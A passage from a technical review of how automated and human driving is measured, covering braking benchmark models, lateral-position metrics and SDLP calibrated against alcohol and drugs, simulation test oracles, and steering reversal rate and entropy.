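| First model | 7.6 m/s² | 0.5 s later | 3 |
| Second model | 6 m/s² | 0.7 s earlier | not reported in the thesis summary |

In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) reports that the first model braked harder than the second but reacted too late to avoid three collisions that the real drivers had avoided. The second model often began braking before the other car had moved far sideways. Olleja concludes that the first model is not careful enough and that the second is sometimes too careful to count as competent.

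The three crashes are limited evidence of how the models compare with human drivers, because all 38 events were selected as ones in which the real driver avoided a crash. The models could match that record but not improve on it. A fairer comparison of crash rates would also include events in which human drivers crashed. The difference in timing is more informative, but some of the first model's apparent delay may come from how Olleja and colleagues defined a reaction. They counted a real driver as reacting once deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², and lifting a foot off the accelerator can be enough to produce that.

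A study by Mattas and colleagues, which Olleja cites, also supports the criticism of the second model. The study used drone recordings of German motorways and found that one of the regulation's models often reacted to small sideways movements by cars that were not changing lanes. An ADS that behaved like this model might brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, the journal version by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, says the models need substantial improvement and should better reflect the urgency of a situation. A proposed amendment to UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general standard and lets manufacturers choose and explain how they apply it. Under that approach, a manufacturer would still need to justify both the deceleration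 it assumes and when braking begins.

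## Lateral position and lane centring

A car can drift into the next lane while keeping plenty of room ahead and braking gently. Lateral position measures this drift as the sideways distance from the vehicle's centre to the lane's centre. A recording gives n readings, y₁ to yₙ, positive to the left of the lane's centre and negative to the right. Researchers summarise these readings in different ways, so two papers that both report "lateral position" may report different quantities.

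### Offset, weaving and clearance

- The mean offset, ȳ, is the average with signs kept. It shows whether the car favours one side.
- The mean absolute error is the average distance from the centre, whichever side the car is on.
- The maximum offset is the largest distance from the centre.
- The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n). It measures how much the car weaves around its own average position.
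- The clearance is the room left between the car's side and the nearer lane edge, (w − w_v)/2 − |y|, where w is the width of the lane and w_v the width of the vehicle.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of clearance on each side. If it is offset 0.3 metres from the centre, the clearance on the nearer side is 0.5 metres. If the offset exceeds 0.8 metres, that clearance is negative and part of the car is outside the lane.

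The table compares three short traces for this car, with four readings each. All values are in metres.

| Trace | Mean offset | Mean absolute error | SDLP | Maximum offset | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

A car that holds a steady offset, a car that weaves around the centre and a car that leaves its lane can all have the same mean absolute error. The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) distinguishes the first two, but it would be zero for a car that held a constant position with two wheels over the line.

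The simple clearance formula assumes that the car points straight along the lane. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, also give a version for a car at an angle ψ to the lane, whose corners reach further out:

c = w/2 − |y| − ½(L|sin ψ| + w_v|cos ψ|),

where L is the car's length. If the car in the example is 4.7 metres long and points 2 degrees off the lane's direction, its clearance at an offset of 0.3 metres falls from 0.5 to 0.42 metres.

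### SDLP, alcohol and drugs

Studies of drugs and driving rely on the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) because impaired drivers weave more. *Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety* describes the standard test, in which a volunteer drives 100 km on a highway, trying to hold a constant speed and a steady position in the slow lane. A camera on the roof tracks the car's distance to the road marking, and an instructor with a second brake pedal sits alongside.

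*A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) describes how the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is calculated from a recorded drive. Researchers take four readings a second, remove data from overtaking and traffic disturbances, and calculate the variance within each 5-km segment. The SDLP for the whole drive is the square root of the pooled variance. Because each segment has its own mean, a driver who keeps 20 cm to the left in one segment and 20 cm to the right in the next does not get a higher SDLP for the shift.

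Louwerens and colleagues calibrated SDLP against blood alcohol about 30 years earlier. Their volunteers drove on a 25-km closed course at 90 km/h with average blood alcohol levels of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 grams per litre (g/L). A curve fitted to the results gave SDLP increases of 2.4 cm at 0.5 g/L, 4.2 cm at 0.8 g/L and 5.1 cm at 1.0 g/L. Most countries set their legal limit at 0.5 g/L, so researchers treat an average rise of 2.4 cm as the threshold for relevant impairment by other drugs. *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine*, for example, applies this threshold to allergy medicines.

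Jongen and colleagues checked the threshold against nine later studies with 182 drivers. Average SDLP rose from 19.6 cm without alcohol to 22.1 cm with it, an increase of 2.5 cm (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The increase is close to the original figure, but the drivers had less alcohol in their blood than the nominal 0.5 g/L. Levels at the start ranged from 0.37 to 0.50 g/L across studies and then fell, so the average during the drives was nearer 0.37 g/L.

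The threshold works for group averages but poorly for individuals, as only 47% of the drivers exceeded it after drinking. Average SDLP without alcohol also ranged from 17.0 to 22.3 cm between studies, a spread about twice the effect of alcohol. A driver's SDLP should therefore be compared with the same driver's sober result on the same kind of road.

A 2.5 cm rise in SDLP is small compared with 0.8 metres of clearance, but it can have a proportionally larger effect on the time a car spends outside its lane. If positions followed a normal distribution around the centre, part of the 1.9-metre car would be outside the lane for about 0.2 seconds per hour at an SDLP of 19.6 cm and about 1 second at 22.1 cm. A steady offset has a much larger effect. A sober driver who kept 0.3 metres to one side, with the same SDLP of 19.6 cm, would be over the line for about 19 seconds per hour. Real drivers correct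 their course near the edge, so these times are useful only for comparison.

Cannabis studies show how much the result depends on the driving task. *Cannabidiol (CBD) content in vaporized cannabis does not prevent tetrahydrocannabinol (THC)-induced impairment* tested THC, the main intoxicating compound, alone and with CBD, which is not intoxicating. *Evaluating possible 'next day' impairment in insomnia patients* tested patients about 10 hours after they took an oral mixture of THC and CBD.

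| Condition | Change in SDLP |
|---|---|
| Alcohol, 0.5 / 0.8 / 1.0 g/L (calibration) | +2.4 / +4.2 / +5.1 cm |
| Vaporised THC, following a car | +3.8 to +3.9 cm |
| Vaporised THC and CBD, following a car | +4.3 to +5.3 cm |
| Either, in a second driving task | no significant change |
| Oral THC and CBD, next day | +0.8 to +0.9 cm, not significant |

On the alcohol scale, the effect of vaporised cannabis would be equivalent to about 0.7 to just over 1.0 g/L in one task and close to zero in the other. These equivalents are rough because the scale comes from a test without a car-following task. In the insomnia study, patients on placebo had an SDLP of 21.6 cm in one simulated drive and 32.2 cm in another, a difference of 10.6 cm, which is twice the effect of 1.0 g/L of alcohol.

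SDLP can reveal impairment that a blood test misses. *Cannabis and Driving in Older Adults* found that drivers weaved more 30 minutes after smoking cannabis, but not at 180 minutes, and that SDLP did not correlate with the amount of THC in their blood.

The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) also leaves out much of driving. *Driving performance and ocular activity following acute administration of 10 mg methylphenidate* calculated it only on straight road and excluded overtaking. *Driving and Multitasking* argues that a single deviation figure omits too much, and measures the number of heading changes separately from the maximum distance to the ideal position. Both were worst when drivers answered a quiz on a tablet.

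None of these calibrations gives a threshold for an ADS. Alcohol impairs attention and reactions as well as steering, so a drunk driver's weaving is a sign of other impairments. A steering controller may weave because its corrections are too strong or its camera image arrives late, and neither fault is strong evidence about whether the vehicle will brake for a pedestrian. Controllers also weave far less than human drivers to begin with. Those that Yang and colleagues tested had a mean absolute error of about 2 cm on dry simulated roads without other traffic. An extra 2.4 cm of weaving would be a large change for such a controller but would use little of the available clearance.

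### DeepHyperion's map of failures

Software testers need to measure how close a simulated run came to failure, even if the car never left its lane. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used lateral position for this in a search for roads that make a lane-keeping system fail. The system was a neural network that steered from camera images in the BeamNG simulator. It had learned from the simulator's autopilot on 30 random roads at up to 15 mph (24 km/h). The test roads had two lanes, clear weather and no other traffic.

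The search scores each run by the smallest value of w/2 − d, where w is the lane's width and d the distance between the centres of the car and the lane. Low scores indicate danger, and a negative score is a failure. The program also keeps a map whose axes are two features of the run, such as the number of turns and the mean lateral position. It fills the map in four steps:

1. It generates 40 random roads and selects 24 that differ as much as possible.
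2. It drives each road and places it in the map cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, slightly alters that cell's road and drives the result.
4. It stores the new road if its cell is empty or if the car came closer to failure than on the road already there.

Random selection prevents the search from concentrating on one kind of sharp bend. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion 10 times, for 10 hours each, with each of five pairs of features. It averaged between 140 and 213 failing roads per run, depending on the pair, compared with 5.2 for an earlier tool, DeepJanus. This comparison overstates DeepHyperion's advantage, because DeepJanus looks only for pairs of similar roads where one causes a failure and the other does not.

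Counting the map cells with at least one failure gives a fairer comparison, because near-identical roads then count only once. The best pair, mean lateral position and the standard deviation of the steering angle, produced failures in 53.4 cells on average, 48.3 more than DeepJanus. Maps that combined mean lateral position with steering variation or with the sharpest bend had clear regions where more than 80% of roads caused failures, but a map based only on the number of turns and the sharpest bend had no such regions.

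Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that the car's behaviour may characterise failures better than the shape of the road does. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because a run fails when d becomes large, and a large d also raises the mean lateral position. Failures will therefore tend to collect at one end of that axis. They also interpret the map in a way that is inconsistent with their definition, treating a lower mean distance from the centre as driving closer to the edge.

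A short excursion after a long stretch of good driving may barely change the mean lateral position. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) instead uses the maximum, which would show the excursion.

### The out-of-bound oracle

An out-of-bound oracle fails a run when the share of the car outside its lane reaches a limit set by the testers. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, the report of a contest between test generators, calls this limit the tolerance and gives the example of 0.5, which fails a car when half of it is outside. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses a limit of 95% from the same contest. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) states that at least 85% of the car must stay in the lane in its own tests, but gives the oracle's setting as 30% outside.

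For the 1.9-metre car, parallel to a 3.5-metre lane, these tolerances correspond to very different offsets.

| Share of the car allowed outside | Offset at the limit |
|---|---|
| none | 0.80 m |
| 15% | 1.09 m |
| 30% | 1.37 m |
| 50% | 1.75 m |
| 95% | 2.61 m |

At an offset of 1.6 metres, the car would touch an identical car coming the other way in the centre of the next lane. A tolerance of 50% or more would therefore fail the car only after a head-on collision. DeepHyperion's score has the same weakness, because it becomes negative only when the car's centre crosses the line. Lenient limits do less harm on the empty roads of these contests, where the aim is to find clear failures, but testers should not use them on roads with traffic.

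Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, allow no part of the car outside. Their simulated car is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors, so the largest permitted offset in a 3.5-metre lane is 0.668 metres. They convert this into a limit on steering errors. A small constant error Δδ, in radians, moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds at speed v. At their test speed of 32 km/h, an error of 1 degree uses up the 0.668 metres in 1.7 seconds. At 90 km/h it takes 0.6 seconds. The same clearance therefore allows much less time to correct a mistake at higher speed.

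A run can fail even when the software has not lost track of the lane. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) describes a test driver that knows the road perfectly and normally aims for the centre, but may cut corners when its "aggression" setting is 1.2 or above. The sensor that the oracle relies on can also fail. When Kim and colleagues deliberately caused violations to check DriveFuzz's oracles, CARLA's lane sensor missed four of them. People might not fail the same runs as the oracle, and *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) calls it unclear whether the oracle is a meaningful test of safety.

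Some benchmarks score distance from the centreline instead. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a lane-keeping rule that fails a car if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centreline for 2 seconds, except at intersections. The 1.9-metre-wide car could fail this rule while still 0.3 metres inside the lane line, and a car that crossed the lane line for 1 second could pass.

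Zhu and colleagues also compared seven path-planning programs before and after their developers optimised them for a benchmark score that excludes lane keeping. The benchmark score rose for all seven, though one gain was too small to be statistically reliable. The lane-keeping score fell for six, with the largest fall from 0.860 to 0.802. Developers who optimise a score without a lateral component may therefore make lane keeping worse without noticing.

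### Controllers that report error and clearance together

Yang and colleagues tested steering and speed controllers in the CARLA simulator on dry, wet and snowy roads. Their own controller uses an AI model to identify the road surface and visibility from camera images, then adjusts its safety limits to match. One comparison controller had no such limits, and another kept the limits for a dry road. The table gives the results on snow with no vehicle ahead, from 18 runs per controller.

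| Controller | Runs completed | Mean absolute error | Average smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 33% | 0.057 m | −0.07 m |
| Fixed limits | 33% | 0.055 m | −0.14 m |
| Adaptive limits | 100% | 0.197 m | 0.18 m |

The only controller that stayed in its lane had a mean absolute error more than three times as high as those of the other two. Yang and colleagues explain that a failed run ends when the car leaves the lane, so the failing controllers' averages come mostly from the easy driving beforehand. Clearance ranks the controllers correctly because it records the worst moment of each run.

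The clearance figures still omit the car's angle, although the controller's limits include it. A 4.7-metre car angled 5 degrees to the lane reaches 0.2 metres further out, which is more than the average clearance of 0.18 metres. This matters on snow, where a car may slide at an angle.

Clearance also does not account for the vehicle ahead. In a wet-road test with a braking lead vehicle, the controller without limits kept more clearance than the one with fixed limits (0.73 against 0.60 metres) but completed only 50% of runs, compared with 94%. Stopping too close to the lead vehicle also counted as a failure.

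The adaptive controller applies the sideways rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to the lane edges, so the clearance a car needs depends on how fast it is drifting towards the edge. At 25 metres per second, a car pointing 1 degree towards the lane edge drifts at 0.44 metres per second. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, it needs 0.23 metres of clearance on a dry road and 0.27 metres on snow. An offset from the lane centre that is safe for a car travelling parallel to the lane may be too large for one drifting outwards.

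### When the centre is not the safest place

Mean absolute error and maximum offset both treat the lane centre as the ideal position. This is reasonable on an empty, straight road, because the centre gives the most room for error on both sides.

In a bend, a car can use the width of its lane to follow a gentler curve. In a lane that turns through 30 degrees with a radius of 50 metres, a car that stays in the centre at 15 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s², which is more than the 3.9 m/s² available on a slippery wet road. If the car enters and leaves the bend 0.4 metres outside the centre and passes 0.4 metres inside it halfway round, the radius of its path increases to 73 metres and the acceleration it needs falls to 3.1 m/s², but this leaves it with half of its clearance. Slowing to 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) would also keep the centred car on the road, so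 the need for a gentler curve does not justify crossing the lane line.

Parked cars and cyclists move the safest position away from the nearside edge. If parked cars stand at the edge of the lane, a door that opens 0.9 metres into it would hit a centred car. Moving over by 0.3 metres would leave a gap of 0.2 metres. A cyclist whose outer handlebar is 0.8 metres inside the lane leaves no gap to a centred car. To pass with a gap of 1.5 metres, the car must move over by 1.5 metres, which puts 37% of its width over the far lane line. An out-of-bound oracle with a 30% tolerance would fail this careful manoeuvre.

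Tests with oncoming traffic give the clearest evidence that lane centring alone is not enough to judge a car's safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the Autoware driving software against oncoming vehicles that encroached on its lane. Autoware collided in 109 of 153 runs. Another 24 runs ended before the vehicles met, so it collided in 84% of the encounters that took place. It did not move aside, and its lane centring was almost perfect, staying throughout within the 0.2-metre tolerance that the assessment uses to decide whether a car has returned to its lane. The tests do not show how many collisions a sideways move would have prevented, especially if an emergency required the car to leave its lane.

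A smaller offset can help before any emergency. A lorry 2.55 metres wide in the centre of the next lane passes a centred car with a gap of about 1.3 metres. If the lorry drifts 0.6 metres towards the car, the gap shrinks to 0.7 metres. If the car had already moved 0.3 metres away, the gap would be 1 metre, provided there was room on its other side.

### Errors in locating the lane

Every measure of lateral position depends on knowing where the lane is. If a camera places the lane's centre 0.3 metres too far to the right, the car will drive 0.3 metres off-centre while its log records an offset of zero. The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) would not reveal the error, because a constant bias does not change the SDLP. A tester needs a separate measurement of the car's position to find the error.

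Random measurement errors increase the recorded SDLP. If they are independent of the car's movement, their variance adds to the true variance. With a true SDLP of 20 cm and errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the recorded value is 22.4 cm. This 2.4 cm increase equals the calibrated effect of 0.5 g/L of alcohol.

Perception errors can also push the car out of position. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) added random noise to what a camera-based controller perceived on two test tracks. In the basic setting, the car kept to its lane with noise of up to 1.8% on the first track and 2.0% on the second. Above those levels it left the centre in curves, and it could not finish the first track at 2.0% or the second at 2.3%. The perception system's own uncertainty was about 1.5% on the first track and 1.3% on the second, so the controller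 had little margin.

Where markings are missing, testers must define a path themselves and may have to rely on satellite positioning. *DrivingBench* (2026), which tests whether general-purpose AI models can drive a real Toyota Corolla, measures progress along a course centreline. Its GPS has a median reported accuracy of 0.9 metres, more than the 0.8 metres of clearance in an ordinary lane. The benchmark therefore sets a wider limit, counting progress only while the car is within 4 metres of the centreline. Reducing the limit to 3 metres would cut one attempt's score from 49% to 17%, because the car swung up to 5.4 metres wide before it recovered.

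## Steering reversal rate

Testers can measure a car's steering directly, as well as the lane position that results from it. The steering reversal rate (SRR) is the number of times per unit of time that the steering changes direction by more than a set angle, called the gap size. Markkula and Engström (2006), in *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric*, point out that a steering-angle sensor is cheap and easy to use on real roads, whereas measuring lane position often requires a camera system. Steering is harder to interpret, however, because drivers may turn the wheel more often both when they keep their lane well and when they keep it badly.

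### From driver effort to a safety measure

The measure comes from research on how people steer, such as the 1971 paper by McLean and Hoffmann that Tang and colleagues cite. On a straight road, drivers turn the wheel back and forth mainly at 0.1 to 0.3 cycles per second (Hz), apparently to keep the car pointing along the road. Each cycle contains two changes of direction, so this produces 12 to 36 reversals a minute if every movement exceeds the gap size.

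Researchers used the count of steering reversals to judge how demanding driving was. In about 5,500 miles of driving on a divided highway, 14 volunteers made small reversals more often at higher speeds and in denser traffic. But Macdonald and Hoffmann (1980), in *Review of Relationships Between Steering Wheel Reversal Rate and Driving Task Demand*, discuss several studies in which the rate fell significantly as difficulty increased. They argue that whether it rises or falls depends on how hard the task is relative to the driver's capacity. For example, a driver with attention to spare might respond to a narrower lane with more corrections, while an overloaded driver might miss some. A low rate can therefore mean either that driving is easy or that the driver is overloaded.

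*Steering Reversals, Measures of Driver Performance and Steering Task Difficulty* (1973), a later report by McLean and Hoffmann, recommended an index combining steering accuracy with control effort. Tang and colleagues list the reversal count on its own. They define it as a number of reversals without a time period, although they call it a rate. A tester who followed that definition literally would get higher values from longer test runs.

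### Counting the reversals

Counting reversals requires a rule for deciding where one movement ends and the next begins. Markkula and Engström found that earlier papers generally lacked a precise definition, so they published an algorithm:

1. Smooth the steering signal with a low-pass filter, which removes fast vibration and keeps slower movements.
2. Find the stationary points, where the wheel stops or changes direction. To do this, subtract the previous angle from the current one at each reading. A difference of zero, or a change of sign between one difference and the next, marks a stationary point.
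3. Count the upward reversals. Start at the first stationary point and compare it with each later one. If the later angle is higher by at least the gap size, count a reversal and continue from that point. If the later angle is lower than the starting angle, move the start there without counting.
4. Flip the sign of the whole signal, repeat step 3 to count the downward reversals, and add the two counts.
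5. Divide the total by the length of the recording in minutes.

Suppose a filtered 15-second recording has stationary points at 0, 1.5, 0.8, 4, 0.5, 1, −0.2 and 0.4 degrees.

| Movement | Size | Gap size 1° | Gap size 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 1.5° | 1.5° up | counts | start of the rise from 0° to 4° |
| 1.5° to 0.8° | 0.7° down | too small | ignored |
| 0.8° to 4° | 3.2° up | counts | completes the rise, which counts once |
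| 4° to 0.5° | 3.5° down | counts | counts |
| 0.5° to 1° | 0.5° up | too small | too small |
| 1° to −0.2° | 1.2° down | counts | too small |
| −0.2° to 0.4° | 0.6° up | too small | too small |

At a gap size of 0.1°, all seven movements count, which gives a rate of 28 reversals a minute. The rate falls to 16 at 1° and 8 at 3°. At 1°, the algorithm counts two upward reversals in a row because the dip between them is too small to count but still splits the rise in two. A slight wobble during a large turn can therefore add a reversal.

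The filter can affect the reversal count as much as the gap size does. Suppose the wheel swings back and forth by 2° once a second. A second-order Butterworth filter, the standard type that Markkula and Engström use, leaves a swing of 1.9° with a cut-off frequency of 2 Hz but only 0.7° with a cut-off of 0.6 Hz. With a gap size of 1°, the same steering therefore counts as 120 reversals a minute at the 2 Hz cut-off and none at 0.6 Hz.

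According to Markkula's *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*, the engineering society SAE standardised the method and its code in 2015. Researchers still have to choose the gap size and cut-off, and some report reversals per second instead of per minute. Gap sizes normally refer to the angle of the steering wheel. At a steering ratio of 15 to 1, turning the steering wheel by 3° turns the front wheels by only 0.2°, so a tester who applied a 3° gap size to the front wheels would count only steering-wheel movements of at least 45°.

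### Large and small corrections

Human steering is jerky even without distractions. Automotive Fleet's *Neuroscience Fosters Insights into Driver Steering* (2015) describes research at Chalmers University of Technology that explains the jerkiness in terms of how people reach for a target with their hand. Distraction changes the number and size of the steering movements.

Markkula and Engström reanalysed data from HASTE, a European project on driver distraction. The data covered 48 drivers in each of two simulators and 24 drivers of an instrumented Volvo on a Swedish motorway. In the visual task, drivers looked for an upward arrow on a display and answered on a touchscreen. In the listening task, they kept track of target sounds in a sequence of 15.

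Drivers who had looked at the display often made an abrupt steering correction, usually of 2 to 6 degrees, as soon as they looked back at the road. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second points 0.5 degrees off course while the driver looks away for 2 seconds, it drifts 0.44 metres, which the driver then has to correct. The listening task mainly added reversals smaller than 1 degree.

Steering movements of different sizes have very different effects on the car. At 25 metres per second, with a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a 3° turn of the steering wheel held for 1 second moves the car about 0.4 metres sideways. A 0.1° turn held for the same time moves it just over 1 centimetre.

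Markkula and Engström recommend a gap size of 3° and a cut-off of 0.6 Hz for detecting visual load, and 0.1° and 2 Hz for mental load. The best gap size for visual load varied with the road and the vehicle, and reached 5° or more in curves. For mental load, the sensor could not measure movements smaller than 0.1°, so a smaller gap size might work better.

*Identifying cognitive distraction using steering wheel reversal rates* (Kountouriotis, Spyridakos and colleagues, 2016) tested the distinction with 16 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. While following a car along a rural road at about 80 km/h, the drivers searched for an arrow on a screen to their left, searched for one on the back of the car ahead, or counted backwards in sevens. They gave all their answers aloud. The table compares each task with driving alone and includes SDLP, which measures weaving in the lane.

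| Task | Reversals of 2.5° or more | Reversals of 0.5° or more | SDLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows on a side screen | more | more | no significant change |
| Arrows on the car ahead | no significant change | more | lower |
| Counting backwards | no significant change | most | lower |

The steering reversal rate calculated with the larger gap size distinguished the task that took the driver's eyes off the road from the other tasks. With the smaller gap size, the rate changed during all three tasks, most strongly during counting.

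The road also had a large effect. Drivers made 1.1 reversals of at least 2.5° per minute on straight sections and 11.6 in gentle bends with a radius of 750 metres. For reversals of at least 0.5°, the rates were 25.8 and 40.2. Drivers did each task for 30 seconds at a time, so on straight sections they averaged only about 0.5 reversals of at least 2.5° in that time. For this reason, Markkula and Engström warn that a large gap size may not suit short tasks.

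### Why mental load can steady the car

Counting backwards made drivers steer more often and weave less. The HASTE experiments produced the same result, although other researchers have found that mental tasks increase weaving. In the Leeds experiment, drivers did not change speed significantly during the tasks, so slowing down does not explain the reduced weaving.

One explanation is that the small corrections keep the car closer to its course. They are large enough to do this, since a 0.5° correction held for 1 second at 80 km/h moves the car about 5 centimetres, and the average SDLP on straight sections was 12.7 centimetres. But Kountouriotis and colleagues caution that small reversals could also be erratic movements that the driver then has to undo. The reversal rate cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it does not measure whether each movement brought the car closer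 to its course.

Cooper and colleagues, whose work Kountouriotis and colleagues discuss, propose instead that lane keeping is a simple task that drivers perform worse when they pay too much attention to it. A mental task takes some of that attention away.

Where the driver looks may also affect SDLP. People doing mental arithmetic tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road. The arrows on the car ahead had a similar effect on gaze and reduced SDLP about as much as counting did, but the same arrows on the side screen did not reduce it. This suggests that gaze direction accounts for at least part of the reduction, though Kountouriotis and colleagues say further studies need to separate gaze from mental load.

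Their side-screen result differs from those of earlier experiments in which visual tasks increased weaving. They compared it with two other experiments in the same simulator and found that SDLP rose considerably only when drivers both looked away and answered by hand. Some of the weaving that researchers attribute to looking away may therefore come from taking a hand off the wheel.

A distracted driver who holds a steadier lane position is not necessarily safer. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, describe experiments in which experienced drivers could stay in their lane using only peripheral vision but responded slowly when the car ahead braked. In NHTSA simulator experiments, a memory task had no detectable effect on SDLP or steering, and the only objective measure that revealed the mental load was drivers' response time to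 signals in a detection task. Markkula and Engström say that researchers still need to establish how changes in steering relate to accident risk.

### When the driver and the software both steer

Some assistance systems turn the steering wheel while the driver is holding it. The recorded angle then reflects both the driver's and the system's steering, so a reversal may come from either one or from a conflict between the two.

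Park, Han and Lee (2018), in *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective*, asked 18 people to type phone messages while driving at about 70 km/h on a straight simulated highway. A lane-keeping system predicted the car's position 1 second ahead and pushed the steering wheel harder the further that position was from the lane's centre. They varied the strength of the push, measured as torque in newton metres (Nm).

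| Assistance torque | Reversals per second | Reversals per minute | SDLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | 0.812 | 48.7 | 0.44 m |
| 2 Nm | 0.879 | 52.7 | 0.36 m |
| 3 Nm | 0.913 | 54.8 | 0.26 m |

The reversal rate rose by 12% and SDLP fell by 41% from the weakest to the strongest setting. The difference in reversal rate between 2 and 3 Nm was not statistically significant. Park and colleagues attribute the higher rate to more frequent corrections by the system rather than to a heavier driver workload. The steadier lane position is consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure how much of each movement came from the driver.

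They also varied how far the predicted position had to be from the centre before the system began to help. Raising this distance from zero to 0.8 metres more than doubled weaving, with SDLP rising from 0.22 to 0.49 metres, but had no significant effect on the reversal rate.

These rates are also about twice the 25.8 per minute that Kountouriotis and colleagues recorded on straight roads, even though Park and colleagues used a larger gap size of 1°, which should lower the count. The simulators, tasks and assistance differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group drove better. Park and colleagues describe their threshold as a change of "more than 1° per second", which could mean the size of a movement or its speed.

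Two other experiments found no effect on the reversal rate. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, tested 12 drivers with no guidance, weak guidance, and guidance strong enough to steer the car alone. Both levels of guidance reduced SDLP but did not significantly change how many reversals of at least 3° drivers made per minute (p = 0.293). Drivers rarely make such large movements when keeping their lane on a straight road, so a smaller gap size might have shown a difference.

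*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a driver and an automated system to share the steering, in a study of 24 drivers. Either both acted on the wheel at the same time, or the system gave up control when the driver applied enough force. During each drive, the system failed without alerting the driver and steered towards a motorcycle.

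Drivers reacted faster and used less force when they shared the wheel continuously, but the reversal rate was practically the same in both modes (p = 0.99). The rate was also not significantly linked to how much control drivers felt they had. George and colleagues calculated it over the whole drive, which lasted about 103 seconds and in which drivers overtook nine vehicles. Steering in and out of the lane probably accounted for many of the reversals and could have hidden a difference between the modes during the few seconds of the failure. George and colleagues suggest that future studies measure specific events instead of averaging over a drive.

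### When only the software steers

An ADS has no mental load and never looks away from the road, so the explanations for a high rate in human drivers do not apply to it. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) also found fewer studies that measured steering (8) than acceleration (17) or collisions (26).

A controller may oscillate because it corrects too strongly or too late. If the steering wheel swings by an angle A to each side f times a second, a simple model in which the tyres do not slip gives the car's sideways swing as

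Y = v²A / (rL(2πf)²),

where v is the speed, r the steering ratio, L the wheelbase, and A is in radians. The swing shrinks with the square of the frequency. The next table applies this to a car travelling at 25 metres per second, and compares it with a car that follows alternating left and right bends perfectly at 80 km/h. Each bend is 200 metres long with a radius of 750 metres.

| Steering | Reversals per minute, gap size 1° | Sideways swing around the intended path |
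|---|---|---|
| 1° to each side, once a second | 120 | 0.7 cm to each side |
| 1° to each side, once every 10 seconds | 12 | 68 cm to each side |
| perfect tracking of the bends | about 7 | none |

The fast oscillation has 10 times the reversal rate of the slow one but barely moves the car sideways, though it may annoy passengers or wear out the steering. The slow oscillation uses most of the 0.8 metres of clearance on each side of a car in an ordinary lane, yet its reversal rate would be normal for a human driver. A low reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that an ADS is keeping its lane safely.

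The bends cause the opposite problem, because the rate includes reversals that the road requires. The steering wheel has to turn about 3° to each side to follow them, so every change from one bend to the next adds a reversal of about 6°. To find unnecessary steering, a tester can work out how many reversals the road requires and subtract them, or compare two software versions on the same road at the same speed.

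Noisy lane detection can also raise the rate. Suppose a camera locates the lane 10 times a second with random, independent errors. Before filtering, about two in three readings will be turning points, or 400 a minute. If the controller turns the steering wheel by 20° for each metre of error, a 5-centimetre error changes the angle by 1°, enough to count as a reversal at that gap size. A 0.6 Hz filter would remove most of these movements, so a tester looking for this fault needs a higher cut-off. In a simulator, the tester can replace the camera's estimate with the true lane position. If the extra reversals disappear, lane detection was probably the cause.

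### Steering entropy and steering-wheel speed

Steering entropy measures how unpredictable the steering is. The original method, which Nakayama and colleagues introduced in 1999, predicts each steering angle from the three before it and records the error. Researchers first find the range, from −α to α, that contains 90% of the errors in a driver's normal driving. They then divide the errors from a test drive into nine bins whose boundaries are multiples of α, and calculate

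H = −Σ pᵢ log₉ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of errors in bin i. H is 0 if all the errors fall in one bin and 1 if they are spread evenly over all nine.

If the middle bin contains 50% of the errors in normal driving, the bins on either side of it 20% each, and the next two 5% each, H is 0.59. If a distraction changes the shares to 30% in the middle bin and 20%, 10% and 5% in successive bins on each side, H rises to 0.80.

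Markkula and Engström compared entropy with their reversal rate and several other steering measures. All of them except the standard deviation of the steering angle responded strongly to visual load, but only entropy and the reversal rate were reasonably sensitive to mental load in every setting. The comparison favours measures with adjustable parameters, because they tried a range of parameter values on the same data and reported each measure's best result. The standard deviation had no parameters to adjust.

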